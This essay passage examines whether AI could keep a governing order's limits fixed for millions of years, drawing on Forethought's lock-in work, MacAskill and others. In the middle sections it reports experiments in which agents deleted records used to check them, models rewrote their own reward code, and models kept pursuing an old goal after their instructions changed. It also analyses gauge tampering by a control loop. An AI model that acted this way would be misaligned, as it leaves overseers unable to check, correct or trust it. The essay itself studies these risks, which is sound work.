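Keeping the same limits in force permanently is a much harder task for a second loop than getting one city through one drought. The strongest case that AI could do this is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call such institutions "ultra-stable", meaning only that they are very stable. They do not cite Ashby, and their argument does not need parameters that jump at a trigger limit.

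They start with why past regimes changed. Foreign armies invaded, rulers died, new technology favoured new values, and soldiers sided with rebels. AI systems do not age, and a regime whose army consists of AI systems that share its aims need not fear a mutiny. Computers can also store a description of those aims without error, and an institution that already has overwhelming power can use loyal AI systems to keep it.

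The difficulty is keeping the AI systems loyal while they learn. If engineers can separate a system's goals from its other knowledge, they only have to protect the goals. But an AI system's values might be mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as human values are. For that case, Finnveden and colleagues propose some safeguards. Before an important decision, the institution starts fresh copies of the original AI, which have had no chance to drift. It describes the situation differently to each copy, lets the copies discuss it, and can take a majority vote. Copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. The institution also avoids any line of argument that keeps undermining the systems' loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues add that treating AI systems this way could be a serious wrong if the systems have moral status.

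They consider the storage of values and the defence of a dominant institution "solid", but are "somewhat less certain" about loyalty, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. They claim only that lock-in is feasible and mostly do not discuss how likely it is.

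In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power might keep a constitution in force permanently. It would train an AI to understand the constitution, give the AI the means to enforce it, store copies of the AI in several places, and reload the original to check whether later versions still agree with it. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

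Complete stagnation is no use to an order built on Ashby's plan, whose institutions have to change. Such an order would need all of the following to be true:

1. It can store the limits exactly.
2. Its sensors go on measuring what the founders cared about.
3. The second loop cannot tamper with its own trigger.
4. Some available setting always satisfies every limit.
5. The risk of failure shrinks fast enough from one crisis to the next.
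6. No outside rival overthrows it.

### Storing the limits

One reader of the essay doubted that data could last a billion years, so Finnveden worked out what it would take. He assumed that a bit of computer memory has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single bit would then have a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. But if a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Keeping five such stores in different places would protect the data against earthquakes and accidents, and it would then take up 25 times its original space.

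A petabyte would have room for stored minds, but a list of essential variables and their limits might fit on a page. By the same method, with three copies of each bit, the chance of any error in that list over a billion years would be about four in a million.

The calculation assumes that faults are independent and that somebody keeps replacing worn-out hardware. If a faulty program rewrote every copy at once, voting among the copies could not correct the error, however many there were. If that happened on average once in 100 million years, it would almost certainly happen within the billion years. Even so, exact storage is the easiest of the six conditions to meet, and most of the difficulty is in working out what the stored words refer to.

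### Keeping the meaning

A sensor can stop measuring what it was meant to measure even if nobody tampers with it, as when people throw away food that an office has counted. Over a long enough time, the meaning of the words that define a limit also becomes uncertain. Suppose an order must provide at least 2,000 calories a day for each person. If some people come to live as computer emulations of human brains, they will need electricity but no calories, and somebody must decide whether they count as persons. If they don't count, the order could switch them all off without any variable reaching its limit. If they do, a company could cause a crisis by creating a billion of them overnight.

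Finnveden and colleagues consider this kind of change especially hard to handle, because most goals depend on other concepts that may shift. They propose storing both a written rule and a mind that understands the goal. An AI could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and later generations could start it up afresh whenever a new case arose.

In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai objected that all the copies might make the same mistake. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new method that seems twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but the AI systems accept it because of a widespread flaw in their reasoning, so they adopt the method and end up producing something other than pleasure.

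Majority votes are a poor defence against this. If eleven copies vote and each independently misjudges one case in ten, the majority will be wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000. But if one case in a hundred contains an argument that fools every copy, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many copies vote.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He replied that a civilisation could protect itself by being "unreasonably conservative" and allowing none of its AI systems to do anything that looked like philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could stop philosophy without also stopping technology, since new technologies, such as the brain emulations, raise philosophical questions of their own.

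Dai's objection is weaker against limits on physical quantities than against an aim such as maximising pleasure, because a reservoir's level can be measured without doing any philosophy. An ultrastable order also stops at the first adequate setting, so it has less reason than a maximiser to look for clever arguments that promise more. It still has to decide whom the reservoir must supply, and every copy of the interpreter could make the same mistake about that.

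### Keeping the second loop away from its trigger

Interpreters must be able to change a sensor when they find that it no longer measures the right thing. But if the second loop can also change the sensor, directly or by influencing the interpreters, the loop can end a crisis by changing the sensor instead of fixing the problem.

A hypothetical water authority has a second loop that can make 1,000 different changes. A hundred of them would end the alarm by saving enough water, and one would end it by making the gauge read too high. A blind search that stops at the first change to end the alarm will alter the gauge in about one crisis out of 101, so the chance that it has done so at least once reaches about 50% after 70 crises. A planner that compares costs might alter the gauge in the first crisis, because adjusting a gauge is cheaper than building a pipeline.

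Ashby's mechanism would make this mistake unusually hard to correct, because a gauge that always reads high never shows the variable reaching its limit and so never triggers the search that might replace the gauge.

AI systems have occasionally done something similar in experiments, as when one line of agents in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* study removed the records used to check them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. In less than 1 per cent of trials, some models went on to rewrite the code that determined their reward, though nobody had trained them to do that. The review considers the evidence weak because the training was artificial, but neither retraining the models not to cheat nor training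 them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. A rate below 1 per cent may be tolerable in a single task, but it is more worrying in an institution that has to get through thousands of crises, because one successful change to the gauge is enough.

There is a good theoretical reply. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter concluded in 2016 that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges possible futures by its current goals. The water authority's planner would then judge each plan by how much water it leaves in the reservoir and ignore what the gauge might read afterwards. Adjusting the gauge adds no water, so the planner would have no reason to do it.

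Designers should build the planner this way, but that protects only the planner. The second loop still keeps any change that stops the alarm, including an accidentally broken gauge. The reply also works only if the planner's current goals are right and stay right. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the stability of a superintelligent system depends partly on whether its goals and rewards come from outside or are intrinsic, such as seeking knowledge. Keeping a city supplied with water is a goal from outside, so it has to survive every change to the system that pursues it.

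Researchers have begun to measure how well agents built on language models keep such goals. In *Technical Report* (2025), all the agents tested tended to drift further from their instructions when tasks were long and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a share-trading simulation, where each agent had to maximise a fund's profits while news and messages pushed it to favour companies with low emissions. The models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when they took over from an older, weaker model that had already drifted, most failed to return fully to the original goal, and only two of OpenAI's models did so consistently.

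This complicates the plan to consult fresh copies. A fresh copy has to learn about the present from records, and if those come from a system that has drifted, the copy may continue the drift. Giving several copies different versions of events will help only if some of the versions come from a source that has not drifted.

A model can also appear steady when it is failing to follow its instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, in line with the record of their past behaviour. All these simulations lasted a few dozen rounds and used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what AI systems would do over centuries.

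An order that lasts for centuries will also replace its AI systems, and the old ones will probably help build the new ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a guarantee about AI behaviour might survive this if each system refused to help build a successor without the same guarantee. According to the paper, this would probably be even harder than steering one system reliably. It would also mean deliberately suppressing people's ability to change the systems' goals, an ability that many researchers regard as a basic safety measure.

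### When no setting works

Even a second loop that always works to protect the essential variables will fail if no available arrangement can keep them all within their limits. Suppose a region receives 100 million litres of water a day. Its people need 40 million for drinking and washing, and its farms need 70 million to grow the minimum amount of food. No tariff, agency or AI model can meet a need for 110 million litres with 100 million. The region could import food or desalinate seawater, but if it can do neither in time, one of the two variables will cross its limit. The order must then fail or move a limit, and if it moves one, its limits were not permanently fixed.

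This becomes more likely as the list of essential variables grows. Suppose an order can arrange its institutions in a million ways, and one arrangement in ten satisfies any given limit, independently of the others. About 10,000 arrangements will satisfy two limits, but only about one will satisfy six. With ten limits, the chance that any arrangement satisfies them all is about 1 in 10,000. Real limits are not independent, since wealth makes most of them easier to meet, but founders who want their list to last still have a reason to keep it short.

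Advanced AI should help by creating wealth and technology, which provide new settings to try in a crisis. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a society with AGI could be extremely rich. But the most extreme protection against drift they describe is to halt technological progress, which would also stop the supply of new settings. They admit that an institution that did so too early might be unable to leave the Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

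Founders could instead rank the limits in advance, so that the order gives up the least important one first. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes goals as a hierarchy in which lower goals serve higher ones, and points out that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a region short of water might close its factories to keep people alive, giving up its limit on unemployment. This is sensible, but then only the limits at the top are fixed in any strong sense.

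### A hundred crises

An order that meets all these conditions can still fail by chance. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each crisis, its chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

If the risks in successive crises are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

As long as no single crisis is certain to be fatal, this product stays above zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. The risks therefore have to shrink quickly.

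| Risk in successive crises | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 | Survives every crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/100 | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, … | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 1/100, 1/200, 1/400, … | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, the risk has fallen below 0.1% by the thousandth crisis, but the order is still certain to fail eventually.

Ashby's machine keeps no record of old solutions, so nothing in it makes the risk fall from one crisis to the next. An order run by AI could learn from each crisis, and Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to correct its mistakes as it notices them. MacAskill thinks leaders who are safe for 10 years might use that time to make themselves safe for another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

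The arithmetic supports his view surprisingly well. If the first period lasts ten years, and every period carries a 1 per cent risk but lasts twice as long as the one before, 20 periods take more than 10 million years, and the chance of surviving them all is 82 per cent. The risks still add up without limit, so the order is not strictly permanent, but it would count as locked in by any practical standard. The doubling is the weak point, because ten safe years may not make the next twenty equally safe, and if AI speeds up technology and politics, each year may contain more crises.

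Some risks may never fall below a certain level. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance of lasting a million years would again be 37 per cent. They argue that AI systems with nuclear power and scattered backups could survive nearly all such disasters. That seems right, but any constant risk, however small, adds up over a long enough time.

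The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent safety is impossible. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes his argument that controlling a superintelligent AI forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. It would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while the AI kept modifying itself. This standard is too strict. The memory in Finnveden's calculation constantly loses bits but keeps its data, because the computer repairs faults faster than they accumulate. Yampolskiy is more convincing when he says that some failures allow no second chance, since an order cannot repair a fault that destroys it or one that it cannot detect.

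### Repair and decay

There is also reason to expect the risks to grow. In *Evolutionary design of regulatory control. II*, a theoretical biology paper, Frank (2019) describes what he calls the paradox of robustness, in which "better error correction begets more errors." When a system compensates well for errors, a sloppy part does less harm, so natural selection does less to remove sloppy parts.

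Frank tuned a mathematical model of a control system for the best performance, then changed one parameter at a time and calculated the loss of fitness. Changes to some parameters reduced fitness much less with a feedback loop than without one. When he put a second feedback loop around the first, the losses shrank much further. He therefore predicts that organisms with more robust control will accumulate more genetic faults in the parts concerned. His outer loop differs from Ashby's second loop because it corrects errors continuously, but both make faults in the inner loop less harmful.

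Frank suspects that the principle applies to designed systems in general, but his models concern organisms, and applying them to institutions is an inference. For example, suppose a water agency fails in one year out of 100, and a second loop rescues the city 19 times out of 20. The city then runs dry in one year out of 2,000. If the agency's managers come to rely on being rescued and let standards slip until the agency fails in one year out of five, the city will run dry in one year out of 100, as often as it would with a careful agency and no second loop.

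Decay doesn't have to go that far. In Frank's theory, robust systems fail less often overall even though their parts get worse. An order could inspect its agencies directly instead of waiting for the reservoir to fall, much as Finnveden and colleagues would keep retesting their AI systems. But inspections cost money every year, and they look unnecessary when the second loop has always worked.

The same thing could happen to the people whom an AI-run order is supposed to serve. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, describes human institutions that lose the ability to plan ahead. Once that ability falls below a certain level, rebuilding it competes for money with AI systems that already plan better, and no institution considers it worth funding. If the AI systems later failed, nobody would be ready to take over.

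### Rivals

Unlike a drought, a rival looks for an order's weak points, and it may have more freedom to act than the order does. An order that must give everyone 2,000 calories a day cannot starve its people to build weapons, but a rival without that limit can.

Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with an institution that has no serious rival. To stay dominant, it would have to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a comparable power or escaping into space. It could run loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than there are people, and could even assign one to watch each person. The researchers calculate that computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost only about 10 dollars an hour in 2022. Their main doubt is about hacking, because centralised power might let one attack do damage everywhere.

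How the world would arrive at a single dominant institution is a separate question. In the discussion of the essay, a reply to one critic concedes that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. It suggests that the competition might end with the powers setting up a common institution as a compromise, or with each becoming stable by itself if defence were much easier than attack.

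MacAskill takes the second possibility seriously, especially if people settle other star systems that are hard to conquer. He grants that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles, did not last. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could also enforce agreements between powers indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. Such enforcement would keep the peace between two orders but also prevent them from agreeing to correct a mistake.

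Keeping the essential variables fixed puts an order at a disadvantage while it still has rivals. Another participant in the discussion asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden answered that it would need to protect only a few crucial files in this way, such as the minds of its decision-makers. That reduces the storage needed, but the limits themselves are still a disadvantage. An order can keep limits that its rivals ignore only if its lead is large enough, and no design for a second loop can guarantee that.

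### The cost of success

Finnveden and colleagues mention the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. Under a worldwide order, people would have no rival system to compare with their own, so the order would have to detect its own mistakes. Ashby's design cannot do this when the mistake is in the list of essential variables.

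If a group of European merchants and landowners in the 1750s had possessed advanced AI, they might have founded an order that kept the price of bread, the yield of taxes and the number of riots within set limits. Many of them would have seen no reason to mention slavery. Their order could have kept bread cheap for centuries while slaves grew the sugar. The slaves' suffering would have pushed a variable to its limit only when they rebelled, and a capable second loop would have found ways to prevent rebellion without freeing anyone. The order would have gone on doing harm while every variable stayed within its limits, like the girl who leaned against the stove because she could not feel pain.

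People in such an order might also stop noticing the harm. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not simply inherit their parents' views. If parents or rulers can choose the values of the people and AI systems that come after them, this source of moral progress could disappear. *Policy myopia* likewise argues that values built into governing systems will persist after people's moral understanding has moved beyond them.

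Even a good list has a drawback if nobody can revise it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set and reset goals as well as achieve them. By this definition, people who cannot change the order's limits have lost some control, even if the order meets their every need. Dai made a related complaint about the whole debate, writing that if the only feasible way to lock in a society's values destroyed 99 per cent of what the future could be worth, that loss would matter more than the feasibility.

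Finnveden and colleagues share some of this worry but also see a case for fixing a few things, such as basic human rights. If a society keeps everything open to change, someone could seize power and lock in something terrible, so preventing bad lock-in may require making some things permanent. They suggest an institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

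Prohibitions suit this purpose better than detailed goals. A ban on torture rules out only a few settings, whereas a duty to maintain a particular religion or economic system rules out most of them. Rights to speak, vote and leave also let people report harms that the founders did not think to measure. If slaves in the 1750s had been able to testify and vote, they would have reported the harms that the social order did to them.

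The founders would first have had to count the slaves as people with rights. Many slave owners regarded property as a basic right and slaves as property, so a permanent list of rights they drew up could have protected slavery. One remedy is to let later voters extend the fixed protections to more people but never withdraw them. But then voters who extended the right to vote to brain emulations could not take it back if a company later made a billion copies of one loyal employee.
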